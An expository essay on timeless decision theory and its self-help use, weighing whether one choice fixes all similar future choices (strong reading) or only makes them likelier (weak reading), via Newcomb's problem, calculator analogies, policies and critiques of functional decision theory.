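# Does One Choice Settle All Similar Choices? Strong and Weak Readings of Timeless Decision Theory

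## Where the claim comes from and the two ways to read it

Timeless decision theory (TDT) is a theory of rational choice that Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, set out in 2009 and 2010. A person who follows it chooses as though she were deciding the result of her reasoning everywhere that same reasoning takes place. Some people have applied the idea to daily life and concluded that whatever they choose today, such as eating a slice of cake, they will also choose on every similar day. Critics reply that a choice only makes similar later choices more likely.

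In March 2011 the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz described how this way of thinking had helped him lose 100 pounds. He used to stop at a pizza shop for garlic knots on his walk home from class. One day he realized that he would weigh less if he did not buy them every day, and he asked himself whether he would give up that day's knots if he could immediately have the full effect of never having eaten them. He much preferred that trade, so he walked past, and he never went in for a snack again. Soon he was treating the rest of his diet the same way, cutting three meals a day to two and dropping all snacks. By his account, he kept to his rules because he believed he would choose next time as he was choosing now, so he was really deciding what he would always do.

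That thought changes a dieter's calculation. The pleasure of eating comes now and the weight gain comes later, and hyperbolic discounting, the habit of valuing a reward roughly in inverse proportion to its delay, makes the later weight gain look small. If today's choice fixes all the others, the dieter has to count the weight gain from all of them now. One reader of Mowshowitz's account worked this out for the doughnuts in an office cafeteria. At 180 calories each, one every working day adds about 13 pounds of body weight in a year. A single doughnut adds about a twentieth of a pound. The dispute is over which of those numbers, or what number in between, the dieter should use when deciding.

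Mowshowitz conceded that diets of this kind almost never work, and he listed what he thought had favored him: unusual willpower in such matters, a liking for rules, full belief in the method, a life in which he could put up with hunger for a while, and his view of every change as permanent. Several of these are reasons to expect his later choices to match his earlier ones whatever theory he held. He had also changed his eating years before he read about TDT, and only afterward recognized the theory in what he had done. His story is decent evidence that the thought can help someone, but much weaker evidence that it is true.

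### Newcomb's problem and three decision theories

A decision theory is a rule for ranking an agent's options, given what the agent believes and wants. The usual method assigns each possible outcome a number for how good it is (its utility), multiplies that number by the probability of the outcome if the agent takes the option, and adds up the products. The total is the option's expected utility, and the agent should take the option with the highest one. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory*, a student reasons that studying is wasted effort whether he is going to pass his exam or fail it, so he may as well not study. He has overlooked that studying changes his chance of passing. Suppose that passing has a utility of 100 for him, that the effort of studying subtracts 10, and that studying raises his chance of passing from 50% to 90%. Studying then has an expected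 utility of 80, and not studying has 50.

The words "if the agent takes the option" are difficult to interpret because an act can be a sign of a good outcome without helping to cause it. For example, when someone tosses a coin of unknown bias, heads on one toss is evidence that the next toss will also land heads, but doesn't affect how it lands. Followers of evidential decision theory (EDT) rank acts by how good an outcome they would expect if they learned they had done the act, while followers of causal decision theory (CDT) rank acts by what the acts would cause.

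The standard case in which the two come apart is Newcomb's problem, which the physicist William Newcomb devised and the philosopher Robert Nozick brought into print in 1969. A predictor studies a person and then sets out two boxes. One is transparent and holds $1,000. The other is opaque, and its contents depend on the prediction: $1,000,000 if the predictor expects the person to take the opaque box alone, nothing if she expects the person to take both. The predictor then leaves, and the contents can no longer change. The person now takes either the opaque box ("one-boxing") or both boxes ("two-boxing"), and the payoffs are these:

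| | Predictor expected one box | Predictor expected both |
|---|---|---|
| Take the opaque box only | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

*Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) discusses a version in which the predictor has been right 99% of the time. A follower of EDT treats her own choice as evidence about the prediction. If she takes only the opaque box, it is 99% likely to be full, and she can expect $990,000 on average. If she takes both boxes, the opaque box is only 1% likely to be full, and her average is $11,000. So she takes only the opaque box. A follower of CDT reasons that her choice cannot change whether the money is already there. In each column of the table, taking both boxes pays $1,000 more, so she takes both. Since the predictor has usually predicted this, she usually gets $1,000.

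This conflict arises even if the predictor is only slightly better than chance, because with these payoffs any accuracy above 50.05% makes the evidential sum favor one box. Neal (2026), in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, uses this low threshold to describe versions that someone could stage today, and argues that the right choice in those is to take both boxes. But he argues that near-perfect prediction would require the predictor to simulate the person's thoughts, and then the person deliberating could not tell whether she was the original or the simulation. Since her choice might cause the box to be filled, even CDT would favor one-boxing.

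Fifty-seven years of argument have not settled the matter. *2020 PhilPapers Survey Results* reports that 31% of 1,071 philosophers favored one box and 39% favored two. Among the 48 decision theorists, 21% favored one box and 73% favored two.

Yudkowsky wanted a theory that takes one box without giving up on cause and effect. He published the outline on the forum LessWrong after another contributor, Wei Dai, asked why he had not explained earlier what the theory was mainly about. *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky, 2009) answers with a one-sentence rule that begins, "Choose as though controlling the logical output of the abstract computation you implement". The rest of the sentence extends the rule to every other run or simulation of that computation. A computation here is a procedure that turns beliefs and aims into a choice, and it can be run by a brain, a machine or a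 good enough model of the brain. A year later, *Timeless Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky, 2010) gave the full treatment, working the rule into causal diagrams that include the unknown results of computations.

In the box problem, a reliable predictor must have an accurate model of how the person reasons. The reasoning runs twice, once in the model and once in the person, and both runs give the same answer for the same reason that two working calculators agree on a sum. A follower of TDT applies the rule by asking which answer would be best for that reasoning to give. The box is full if the answer is "one box", because the predictor's model gave that answer too, and empty if the answer is "both", so she takes one box.

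TDT and EDT recommend the same choices in the cases so far, but they differ when an act and an outcome are correlated for another reason. Yudkowsky imagines a gene that makes people prone to fatal throat abscesses and also makes them like chewing gum. Gum itself lowers the risk a little: among people with the gene, 89% of chewers die of abscesses, compared with 99% of those who abstain, and among people without it the figures are 8% and 11%. On the usual account, a follower of EDT abstains anyway, because chewing would be evidence that she has the gene. (Some defenders of EDT argue that she would chew once she took her own craving into account, but the same argument seems to lead her to take both of Newcomb's boxes.) A follower of CDT chews, and so does a follower of TDT, because the gene is not a copy or a model of her reasoning and her conclusion about gum doesn't determine whether she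 has it.

Anyone who applies TDT to her own habits has to decide whether tomorrow's choice is more like the prediction or the abscess. The prediction matches her present choice because both come from the same reasoning, while the abscess merely tends to accompany the choice because of some lasting fact about her.

Two later theories have succeeded TDT, according to LessWrong's entry on the subject. In Wei Dai's updateless decision theory, the agent evaluates a whole decision policy (a rule that assigns a choice to each situation it might face) without first updating on what it has observed. Functional decision theory, by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, is a more general statement of the idea behind the other two. Writers on self-control have kept using the name TDT.

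### From the theory to self-help

Dieting already appears in Yudkowsky's 2010 paper, where he imagines that people surrounded by chocolate-chip cookies have evolved the ability to make resolutions that take effect automatically, with no chance to reconsider. Someone with that ability should resolve to take one box before the predictor examines her. Yudkowsky points out that this is right under all the rival theories, because the resolution would cause the predictor to fill the box. Real dieters reconsider constantly, but Mowshowitz's method amounts to treating an ordinary decision made outside a pizza shop as if it had the force of one of these resolutions.

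He justified this by arguing that TDT needs another agent whose choices are tied to one's own, and that everyone's future self is such an agent. But this requires more than TDT guarantees. Yudkowsky and Soares say only that an agent does not imagine her decision function giving one output today and another tomorrow "on the same input". Tuesday's walk past the shop gives her a different input from Monday's, because her appetite, mood and company differ and she remembers Monday. Another of Mowshowitz's readers made the related point that people sometimes turn down junk food because they have been eating it all week, in which case eating it earlier makes them less likely to eat it later.

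Seven years later, the blogger alkjash turned the claim into an exercise in *Hammertime*, a thirty-day course in what alkjash calls instrumental rationality, meaning skill at reaching one's goals. *TDT for Humans* (alkjash, 2018), the post for day 19, dated 28 February 2018, quotes Yudkowsky's one-sentence rule and restates it for daily use. It tells readers that each time they decide something, they should commit to deciding the same way in all "conceptually similar situations" in the future, and weigh the choice as if the long-term rewards of repeating it would arrive at once. For an ideal agent of the right kind, alkjash adds, this works, and one decision really does take off the 100 pounds. The post invites anyone who has not tried living this way to stop reading and do so for a week.

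Yudkowsky's sentence covers other runs of the same computation. This one extends the rule much further, to conceptually similar situations such as next month's dinner with friends, where the person may be tired, drunk, or thinking about something else.

In the second half of the post, alkjash retracts much of this, writing that humans differ so much from timeless agents that following the rule as stated would take an unacceptable amount of self-deception. One reason is that a person is partly a loose collection of drives, only one or two of which are active at any time, and the drive that makes a resolution cannot bind the inactive ones. For example, alkjash watched a full season of *Game of Thrones* on a thirteen-hour flight and stayed in a hostile mood for a day afterward. Someone who had resolved the week before to be kind would not have foreseen that the airline would offer so few comedies.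 Another reason is that a person who wants to escape an old commitment can usually find some way in which the new situation is different. Every act also changes the brain that will make the next decision, sometimes in unintended ways. alkjash therefore proposes a weaker rule, the "Ten Percent Shift", under which a single decision has a tenth of the value of making it forever.

Commenters on the post then argued over what the full rule had been claiming. One thought that talk of commitment missed the point, which was to notice that one already *will* decide the same way in all similar situations. A person who takes an extra fry is therefore also taking every extra fry that comes of being someone who takes them. Read this way, the rule is a prediction about what one will do, so unlike an instruction to commit oneself, it can be false. A reply in the thread suggested that it might be false because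 the present situation is unusual simply in that the person is thinking about it. Dieters decide consciously on only a small fraction of the occasions when they eat, and a conclusion they reach while paying attention may have little effect on the rest.

### The strong and the weak reading

Another comment under *TDT for Humans* distinguished the two positions. The commenter objected to claims "stronger than reality" and wrote that it is "not actually literally true" that a person who makes a decision today will make the same decision in all analogous situations. According to the commenter, one can truthfully say that deciding this way today makes it "more likely" that one will decide the same way in such situations later.

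The strong reading: whatever a person chooses now, she will also choose in every analogous situation.

The weak reading: choosing something now makes it more likely that a person will choose it in later analogous situations.

In both readings, an analogous choice is a choice in another situation that is alike in the respects that matter to the decision. People disagree about which respects those are. This disagreement matters more for the strong reading, because a single analogous situation in which the person chooses differently refutes it. The weak reading allows any number of exceptions, but it is vague, since any increase in the probability of the later choice satisfies it.

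The two readings differ in how much weight a person should give to one act. Suppose a smoker expects to face the same temptation once a day for a year. If the strong reading is true, accepting today's cigarette means smoking 365 of them, and she should weigh it accordingly. If her choices have no bearing on one another, it means smoking one. On the weak reading, the number is somewhere in between, and to estimate it she has to find out how strongly today's choice bears on the others.

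Overstating the figure can do harm, and the commenter's example was the gym. A person who has learned to treat each visit as a decision about all visits has to treat a missed one the same way. She concludes that she is someone who does not go, feels ashamed and discouraged, and finds it harder to go the next time. The commenter thought that many people in this position first need the opposite lesson, that they have missed only one afternoon. But the commenter also considered that lesson incomplete, because what a person does today still has some effect on what she does later.

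## What the strong reading says and where it holds

### One sentence, three claims

When a dieter tells herself that whatever she chooses now she will choose every time, she may be predicting her later choices or resolving to make them match this one. Or she may only be reminding herself to count the effects of all the similar choices when she weighs this one, as if it settled them. Only the prediction can be true or false. She can keep or break the resolution, and the rule for weighing choices is good or bad advice depending on how well people do when they follow it.

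The strong reading is the prediction, but people who argue for it often state the resolution or the rule of evaluation instead. *TDT for Humans* asks readers to make a resolution, which one of its commenters turned into a prediction. TDT itself supplies only the rule of evaluation. Yudkowsky's sentence, which begins "Choose as though", neither predicts what anyone will do later nor requires a promise. *How I Lost 100 Pounds Using TDT* (Mowshowitz, 2011) mixes all three. Mowshowitz's rules for eating were resolutions, he kept to them by predicting his later choices, and he came to judge each choice by asking which rules would be best to follow.

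The prediction and the resolution are easy to confuse because both give a person a view of her own future. *Prediction and Decision* (2026) argues that they differ because a prediction rests on evidence of what is likely and a decision rests on reasons for acting. The dieter should predict whether she will refuse cake next month by looking at what she did after earlier resolutions, but she decides whether to refuse it by thinking about her health and how much she likes cake. She may feel that she knows what will happen next month because she has just decided to refuse cake for good, even though her reasons for refusing were probably just as good the last time she gave up on a diet.

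The rule of evaluation is accurate for a smoker if the prediction holds whether she accepts today's cigarette or refuses it. But if she will accept every other cigarette this year whatever she does today, accepting today's matches her later choices while settling only one cigarette. If the prediction is false, the rule exaggerates how much today's choice settles. It may still help her, as a clock set ten minutes fast can get someone to work on time, but its usefulness is no evidence for the strong reading. A resolution can help make the prediction true, but only for someone who tends to keep resolutions.

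A defender of the strong reading needs a reason to think that separate choices must come out the same. Yudkowsky's argument for TDT offers one, starting with the example of pocket calculators.

### From calculators to choices

Suppose someone writes a letter, puts a copy in each of two envelopes, and sends one to Mars and the other to Venus. A person who has not seen the letter opens the Mars envelope and learns what the Venus envelope holds. The contents agree because both were copied from the same letter, not because anything travelled between the planets. If she had already read the letter, she would have learned nothing new about one envelope by opening the other. In this sense, the letter screens off each envelope from the other.

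The computer scientist Judea Pearl and others developed this idea into a general theory of causal diagrams, in which arrows run from causes to effects. If neither of two events causes the other, an observer who knows all their common causes and has seen none of their joint effects should not change what she expects of one event when she learns about the other.

*Timeless Decision Theory and Meta-Circular Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky, 2009) replaces the envelopes with calculators. A factory on Earth makes two of them and sets both to work out 123 × 456. An engineer inspects them completely before one leaves for Mars and the other for Venus. She now knows every physical fact the two share, so by the rule about common causes her expectations about the two displays should be independent. But she has not done the multiplication herself, so when she learns that the Mars calculator shows 56,088,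 she rightly becomes confident that the Venus calculator does too.

Yudkowsky uses bets in his 2010 paper to show how badly an observer would do if she treated the two calculators' displays as independent. In his version, calculators in Mongolia and on Neptune both compute 678 × 987, and the observer knows only that the answer is either 669,186 or 669,168. She gives each answer a probability of 50%. If the displays were independent, there would be a 25% chance of seeing 669,186 in Mongolia and 669,168 on Neptune. A ticket paying $100 for that combination would then be worth $25, but no sensible person would pay even ten cents for it.

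Either the rule about common causes is wrong, then, or the diagram is missing a common cause. Yudkowsky keeps the rule and adds a point to the diagram. It stands for the unknown result of 123 × 456, and an arrow runs from it to each display. This is the logical node. When the engineer hears about the display on Mars, she learns the result, and from the result she infers the display on Venus. Yudkowsky warns against picturing the node as an object that pushes the calculators around. It represents something the engineer has not worked out, and a person who knew every consequence of her own beliefs would not need it. (Whether a choice can be said to bring about anything through such a node is a separate dispute.)

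Yudkowsky next replaces the multiplication with a decision. He imagines Andy, a person whose mind runs on a computer, facing Newcomb's two boxes. Just after seven, the predictor copies Andy and his surroundings, runs the copy, sees which boxes the copy takes, and fills or empties the opaque box accordingly. Andy decides at eight. An observer who knew Andy's exact state at seven, but had not worked out what he would do, would still expect him and the copy to choose the same way. Her diagram therefore needs a logical node for the result of Andy's decision-making, with one arrow to the copy's choice and another to Andy's.

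Most followers of CDT could accept all this as a description of somebody else. They too would expect a player who takes one box to find it full. Yudkowsky objects that they drop the diagram when they make their own choice, and imagine that choice varying while the copy's stays fixed. He thinks Andy should use the same diagram as the observer. A follower of CDT can reply that predicting and choosing are different tasks and may require different diagrams, so this step is more open to dispute than the one about calculators.

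### The formula

*Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory* turns the diagram into a rule for choosing. In slightly tidier notation than the original, the agent should pick

argmax over A of Σ over O of U(O) × P(C = A □→ O | R)

The symbols mean the following.

- A is an action open to the agent, and O is a possible outcome.
- U(O) is the utility of that outcome.
- C is the result of the computation that the agent is running in order to decide, so "C = A" supposes that her reasoning ends in action A.
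- The arrow □→ means "if the first thing were so, the second would be so".
- R is what the agent knows about the rest of the universe, and the upright bar before it means "given".
- P is a probability, here the probability that O would come about if her reasoning ended in A.
- Σ adds up the products for all the outcomes, and argmax selects the action with the highest total.

Apart from C and the arrow, this is the ordinary expected-utility calculation. To work out what would happen if C were A, the agent performs what Pearl calls surgery on the diagram. She cuts the arrows leading into the logical node, sets the node to A, and recalculates everything downstream of it. An agent using CDT performs the same surgery on the physical act instead. An agent using EDT performs none, because she considers only what the act would be evidence for.

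In Newcomb's problem, an agent's choice depends on where she makes the cut. Suppose that the opaque box was full in 63 of the last 100 games and that the predictor has never been wrong. A CDT agent who has not yet predicted her own choice cuts at the physical act. That act can't affect the box's contents, so she leaves the chance that it is full at 63%. She then calculates that taking one box is worth $630,000 and taking both is worth $631,000. A TDT agent cuts at the logical node, which is upstream of the prediction, so she calculates $1,000,000 for one box and $1,000 for both.

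For someone thinking about her habits, it matters just as much what the surgery leaves alone. Suppose that a smoker has a temperament that inclines her to accept cigarettes today and tomorrow alike. Accepting one today might then be a sign that she will accept one tomorrow. But her temperament lies upstream of her reasoning, and the surgery has cut the arrows coming from there. TDT tells her to take into account whatever she already knows about her cravings and then to draw no further conclusions about them from the choice she is considering. This answers the question of whether tomorrow's cigarette is more like the prediction or the abscess. It is like the prediction only if it depends on the same logical node as today's. Two choices can be closely correlated without meeting that condition. (The formula also counts the ordinary physical effects of smoking today, such as a stronger craving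 tomorrow, but CDT counts those as well.)

The formula takes the diagram as given, so the smoker cannot use it to find out whether tomorrow's choice depends on that node. *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory* acknowledges gaps in how to draw the diagrams, including those with computations "uncertainly correlated to other computations". If she already believes the strong reading, she will draw arrows from the node to all 365 of the year's temptations and count 365 cigarettes when she applies the formula. If she thinks that each day's reasoning is a new problem, she will draw one arrow and count one. The strong reading is therefore a belief about herself that she has to bring to TDT, since it does not follow from the theory.

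### When two choices must agree

Yudkowsky distinguishes an algorithm from a computation, and much of the confusion about habits comes from missing this distinction. "Multiply by three" is an algorithm, and its output depends on the number it receives. "Multiply 678 by 987" is a computation, with all its inputs specified and only one possible result. His theory assumes that the same computation always has the same output, but not that the same algorithm does. A person's way of deciding what to eat is at best an algorithm, and only a particular decision on a particular evening is a computation.

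In symbols, let f be the procedure by which someone decides and x the input on which it works, which includes what she sees, feels and remembers. On one occasion she chooses f₁(x₁), and on another f₂(x₂). These choices are bound to agree if three conditions hold:

- the procedure is the same (f₁ = f₂);
- the input is the same (x₁ = x₂);
- there is no noise, so that on each occasion she does what the procedure returns.

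The two calculators meet all three conditions. The guarantee fails if one of them adds instead of multiplying, receives different numbers, or has a damaged transistor.

The conditions are sufficient but not always necessary. Different procedures can be bound to agree. Gauss, as a schoolboy, is said to have added the numbers from 1 to 100 by a shortcut and got 5,050, as would a classmate who added them one at a time. Two minds also don't have to match as a whole. *Notes on "Can you control the past"* argues that it is enough for the part that makes the decision to run more than once, and that this part is much smaller than a mind. Inputs can also differ in ways that the reasoning ignores. Yudkowsky imagines the predictor running a million copies of Andy in rooms painted every color except the green of the real room. If 999 out of 1,000 copies take one box, the predictor can be 99.9% confident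 that Andy will too.

It is harder to say how different two evenings can be before this stops working. One could make the strong reading true by counting situations as analogous only when the procedure and input are exactly the same and there is no noise. But then a dieter could not use it to conclude anything about next month's dinner.

Noise causes a different problem, because it makes one calculator's display less reliable evidence of what another will show. *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory* describes three calculators whose transistors have a small random fault. Two show 56,088 and one shows 56,086. An observer who does not know the answer would infer from the displays that the odd one out has probably made a mistake. Suppose that each calculator shows the right answer 99% of the time and the other of these two numbers 1% of the time, and that the observer initially considered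 both numbers equally likely to be right. After she sees the three displays, the odds are 99 to 1 in favor of 56,088, and she should be about 98% sure that a fourth calculator will show it. If the calculators were faultless, a single display would have made her certain.

With more noise, one result is weaker evidence about the next. Yudkowsky considers the possibility that Andy is so unsteady that tiny disturbances send 70% of his copies one way and 30% the other. Suppose an observer knows this but not which way the majority goes. If she sees one copy choose, and the disturbances are independent, she can assign only a 58% probability to the next copy making the same choice.

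Because the strong reading makes a claim about every similar choice, even a little noise can make it false. Imagine a smoker who reasons in the same way from the same input each day for a year, but has a 1% chance each day of doing the opposite of what she concluded. She has less than a 3% chance of getting through all 365 days without a slip, so the strong reading is almost certainly false of her. But it is still nearly right as a guide to weighing the choice, because she will smoke about 361 cigarettes in the year if her reasoning favors smoking and about four if it favors refusing. Yudkowsky likewise doubts that randomness changes TDT's advice in his cases when the probabilities are close to 0 or 1. A different procedure or input can make the strong reading a much worse guide than noise does, because either can reverse the conclusion itself.

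To model a predictor who is good but not perfect, Yudkowsky draws an arrow from the person's computation to the prediction and attaches a probability to the arrow. He calls this reasoning "somewhat ad-hoc". An arrow of the same kind could represent a later choice that only tends to agree with the present one, and TDT would then accommodate the weak reading.

### Choosing acts and choosing policies

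The strong reading is trivially true of a decision policy, since a policy always gives the same choice for the same situation, just as a price list has one price for each item. When applied to a person, the reading implies that she will still be following her current policy on each later occasion, which could easily be wrong.

In *TDT for Humans*, alkjash reports having different personalities in Chinese and in English, so alkjash might accept a dessert when speaking one language and refuse the same dessert when speaking the other. This can still be described as a single policy that takes the language as part of its input, but then a dinner in Chinese and a dinner in English have different inputs. Mood, drink and tiredness can be added to the input in the same way. Anyone can be described as following one policy for life if each situation is described in enough detail, but the more detailed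 the descriptions, the fewer situations count as the same.

A person can follow one simple policy without making the same choice every time. "Have dessert if I had none yesterday" is a fixed policy, and a person who sticks to it eats dessert every other day. If she reasons that having it tonight means having it every night, she counts about twice as many desserts as she will eat.

Wei Dai made the role of the input explicit in *Towards a New Decision Theory* (Dai, 2009), the post that introduced what became updateless decision theory. The agent is a program, S, that takes an input, X, containing all its memories and everything it senses, and returns an output, Y. It compares possible outputs by working out, for each one, what would happen if every run of S on input X returned it. The strong reading is exactly true of those runs. But a person who remembers yesterday has a different X today,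 so their choices on the two days are not runs on the same input.

Dai revised the theory in 2010 so that the agent chooses a whole policy at once. A dieter can compare "never have dessert", "have dessert only at weddings" and "have dessert every other day" by adding up the effects of each over a year. She no longer has to decide whether a wedding is analogous to a Tuesday, because the policy can treat them differently.

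An agent who follows the theory also keeps counting situations she already knows she is not in. Dai's post illustrates this with a case called counterfactual mugging. An agent has $100, and a reliable predictor tosses a coin. If it lands heads, the predictor asks her for the $100. If it lands tails, the predictor gives her $10,000, but only if it expects that she would have paid on heads. A policy of paying leaves her with $5,050 on average, and a policy of refusing leaves her with $100. Someone who considers only the heads outcome once she sees it must choose between keeping $100 and ending up with nothing, so she refuses. A follower of updateless decision theory still counts the tails outcome, so she pays. Similarly, a dieter who had chosen her policy in January would judge the dessert in front of her by the value of the whole policy, however good the dessert looked.

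Choosing a policy cannot guarantee that anyone will follow it. When a person settles on a policy on Monday, she makes a resolution, and she was supposed to learn from the prediction whether she would keep it on Tuesday. Theorists do not assume this kind of constancy even in idealized agents. Demski (2025), in *Understanding Trust*, examines the conditions under which agents keep their properties over time and sketches results for several versions of updateless decision theory.

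Comparing policies does not require an unusual decision theory either. One reader of Mowshowitz's story suggested that Mowshowitz had simply noticed that his strategy was to overeat every day, and had picked a better one. A follower of CDT can do the same, as long as picking a strategy affects what she does later.

A few habits come close to what the calculator argument needs. Another of Mowshowitz's readers used his method to start flossing, and thought it suited the task because the scene hardly varies: every night after dinner there is the same tiredness and the same urge to skip it. Even this reader claimed only that each night's decision was "probably" the decision for every night. Eaters and smokers are further from the calculators, in these respects:

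- Their procedure changes from one occasion to the next, and often they act without deciding anything.
- Their input changes. The calculator on Venus has no record of what the one on Mars displayed, whereas a smoker remembers that she refused yesterday and may treat herself today because of it.
- They are noisy. A person can conclude that she should refuse and find herself accepting a minute later.
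- Much of what makes their choices alike, such as dependence on nicotine or a large appetite, lies upstream of their reasoning, where TDT tells them not to count it as something the present choice decides.
- They have no means of holding themselves to a policy.

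## Which choices count as analogous

The strong reading is vague until its defender specifies which choices count as analogous. Suppose a woman eats a slice of cake at a colleague's leaving party. If only exact repetitions count, she learns nothing from it about any choice she will actually face. If every occasion with cake counts, the strong reading is false as soon as she declines a slice because she is full. A defender has to describe a class of situations that is wide enough to matter to her and narrow enough that she always makes the same choice within it.

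### Trying the claim on real habits

Mowshowitz's story is a hard case for the strong reading. He had bought garlic knots on earlier walks home, from the same shop on the same route, and then one day he didn't. If that day's choice was analogous to the earlier ones, they did not settle it, and the strong reading is false. If it was not analogous, something other than the route or the shop must have made it different.

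The obvious candidate for what makes the choices analogous is the question he asked himself that day, about having the full effect of never having eaten the knots. A defender can say that the strong reading applies only to choices a person makes while thinking about all the similar ones. His earlier purchases are then not counterexamples, because he made them without that thought. But this restriction also excludes every later day when he walks past the shop thinking about something else. If he refuses the knots on those days too, something other than the strong reading must explain it, such as a new habit.

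The commenter under *TDT for Humans* who raised the problem of attention recognized that this also changes the calculation. Suppose a dieter reaches for food 40 times a week and stops to think on four of those occasions. If her choices agree only when she stops to think, today's choice represents four choices a week, and she overstates its importance tenfold if she counts all 40.

Recent history, such as a week of junk food that makes someone want a salad, also makes it hard to decide which situations belong in the same class. If descriptions of situations leave history out, the seventh burger in a row falls in the same class as the first in a month, but if they include all of it, nearly every day is in a class of its own.

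How much these problems matter depends on the habit. Flossing hardly varies from night to night, and having flossed recently rarely makes people skip it, whereas each meal affects the appetite for the next. A class as broad as "evenings after dinner" might therefore work for flossing, while "dinners with dessert" would fail within days. Testing this requires fixing the class beforehand and then watching what the person does. If a defender of the strong reading waits for an exception and then calls that situation different, no evidence can count against the reading, but nobody can use it to predict anything.

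### Boundaries that suit the person drawing them

The person who wants to make an exception has the most reason to redraw the class of analogous choices. alkjash calls this "conceptual gerrymandering", after the practice of drawing electoral districts to favor a party. Anyone can make a problem look big or small by drawing a wide or narrow boundary around it. Suppose a woman resolves in January to refuse dessert, then is offered birthday cake in March and decides that her resolution never covered birthdays. She may be right about her own behavior, if she does refuse on ordinary days and accept on birthdays. But she drew the boundary when she already wanted the cake, and next week she can decide that Fridays are different too. People can also widen the class when that suits them, counting one visit to the gym as the start of a lifelong habit but one missed visit as an isolated event.

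It helps to state the boundary clearly in advance, as people do when they adopt a firm rule, but alkjash thinks this only reduces the problem. Situations differ in so many respects that nobody can list the ones that will matter, let alone decide where to draw the line on each. What people notice also changes. alkjash reports almost routinely reading articles that shift attention so much that situations which once seemed similar now seem altogether distinct. A dieter may sincerely see a difference that she could not see in January, and she has no easy way to tell whether it is an insight or an excuse.

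alkjash's answer is repetition. Once a person has made the same decision ten times in different circumstances, she can treat those ten occasions as points that mark out a region, and commit herself to deciding the same way everywhere inside it. The region is the points' convex hull, the smallest shape without dents or holes that contains them all. If she has refused dessert when hungry and when full, and both alone and in a crowd, then a dinner with one friend when she is moderately hungry falls somewhere in the middle.

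The hull of ten decisions covers less than this suggests. Three points can span a triangle but not a solid, and ten points can span at most nine dimensions. If situations differ in more than nine independent respects, as alkjash's own complaint about their complexity suggests, the hull has no volume, and almost every new situation lies outside it. The dieter must first decide which differences to ignore to get a useful region from ten decisions, and that was the original problem.

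### Motives that take turns

Even if it were clear which choices count as analogous, different parts of a person might be making them. alkjash uses the word "spirits" for the drives that take turns directing a person. Each serves a basic need, such as hunger, friendship, curiosity or justice, and they have different information and aims. Two of alkjash's friends reliably bring out a competitive, even cruel, side that is happy to lose something as long as the other person loses too. Some spirits stay dormant for years. When alkjash met old high school friends one December, the old roles came back, along with many faded memories.

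In the notation of the previous section, two choices can differ because f₁ and f₂ differ, even if x₁ and x₂ are the same. Hunger might determine whether someone eats dessert on one evening, and the wish to please a host might determine it on another. As alkjash points out, this would be a problem even if each spirit were completely consistent.

A narrower claim is that whatever a motive leads a person to choose now, it will lead her to choose in every similar situation where that motive determines her choice. This may well be closer to the truth, but it is much less useful to a dieter. She tends to think about her diet when she is calm and not very hungry, so her conclusions would carry over to other calm moments, when she needs them least.

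Repeating a decision may also help later choices agree with it. alkjash suggests that someone who makes the same decision ten times in a row will have made it in many states of mind, and will probably have had to win over most of her spirits. If so, her later choices agree because of all ten decisions, and the first decision settled very little by itself.

### Which computation does a brain run?

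*Cheating Death in Damascus*, by Levinstein and Soares, describes functional decision theory (FDT), the successor to TDT, as resting on the idea that several implementations of one mathematical function have identical results for logical reasons, not causal ones. Two choices would then be analogous if they came from the same function. Applying this seemingly exact definition still requires a judgment about when two brains, or one brain on two evenings, implement the same function.

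The economist Robin Hanson posed the question in the title of an October 2009 LessWrong post, *What Program Are You?* Dai's *Towards a New Decision Theory* splits an agent into a program S and data X, which can be done in many ways. If a woman's craving for sugar is part of the program, she runs a different program when the craving passes, but the craving could also be data, in which case she runs the same program on a new input. At one extreme, the program is just the laws of physics and everything particular about her is data, so she runs the same program as any other physical object. At the other extreme, all her memories belong to the program, and she never runs the same one twice. Exact copies with identical inputs agree however one makes the split. For other agents, whether they run the same program depends largely on the split.

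The philosopher William MacAskill pressed a similar point against Yudkowsky and Soares in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (2019). He imagines an ordinary calculator and a foreign one that shows a minus sign exactly when the first does not. If the minus sign means the same in both countries, the foreign calculator works out the sum and then reverses its sign, so the two run different algorithms. If people in the foreign country use the sign to mark positive numbers, both run the same algorithm and differ only in notation. MacAskill holds that there are just two physical processes, and no further fact about which algorithm they "really" run. He adds that most accounts of physical computation allow one process to run many algorithms at once. Some part of the US economy might, by coincidence, match the structure of a person's decision-making, and a follower of FDT would then have to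 imagine the economy changing along with her choice.

Whether two choices about food count as the same also depends on interpretation. Suppose a woman refuses cake from a host who is dieting and accepts it from a host who has spent the afternoon baking. She has chosen differently if the outputs are "eat" and "don't eat", but the same way twice if they are "please the host" and "disappoint the host". So the strong reading needs a rule for which choices count as the same, as well as a rule for which situations do.

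MacAskill's other main objection is that FDT's recommendations can depend on tiny physical differences. In one case, a physical condition, such as a brain lesion, tends to make people take one box in Newcomb's problem and also tends to cause the opaque box to be full. A follower of FDT treats this as a mere correlation and takes both boxes. In a second case, another agent examines the player, sees that the condition will make her take one box, and puts the money in. This looks like prediction, so presumably she should take one box. MacAskill places a series of cases between these two, with agents that only partly understand what they are doing and processes that become slightly more like a predictor at each step. Somewhere in the series, a minute physical change must switch the recommendation, and he finds it very implausible that what a person ought to do could depend on such a change. On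 the strong reading, something similar would happen to a dieter over a series of evenings, each a little more tiring than the last. At some point, a slight increase in tiredness would reduce the number of desserts at stake from hundreds to one.

The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz, who refereed Yudkowsky and Soares's paper for a journal, raised a different worry about how far the effects of one choice extend. A follower of FDT evaluates an act by supposing that her decision function outputs it for the problem she faces. In *On Functional Decision Theory*, Schwarz asks whether she may hold fixed the function's outputs for other problems. If not, she will sometimes choose an act because of the advantages of a different act in a different kind of problem. For instance, she might refuse dessert because a function that refuses dessert would also refuse the third glass of wine. But if she holds her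 answer about wine fixed, she needs a reason to let her answer about next week's dessert vary.

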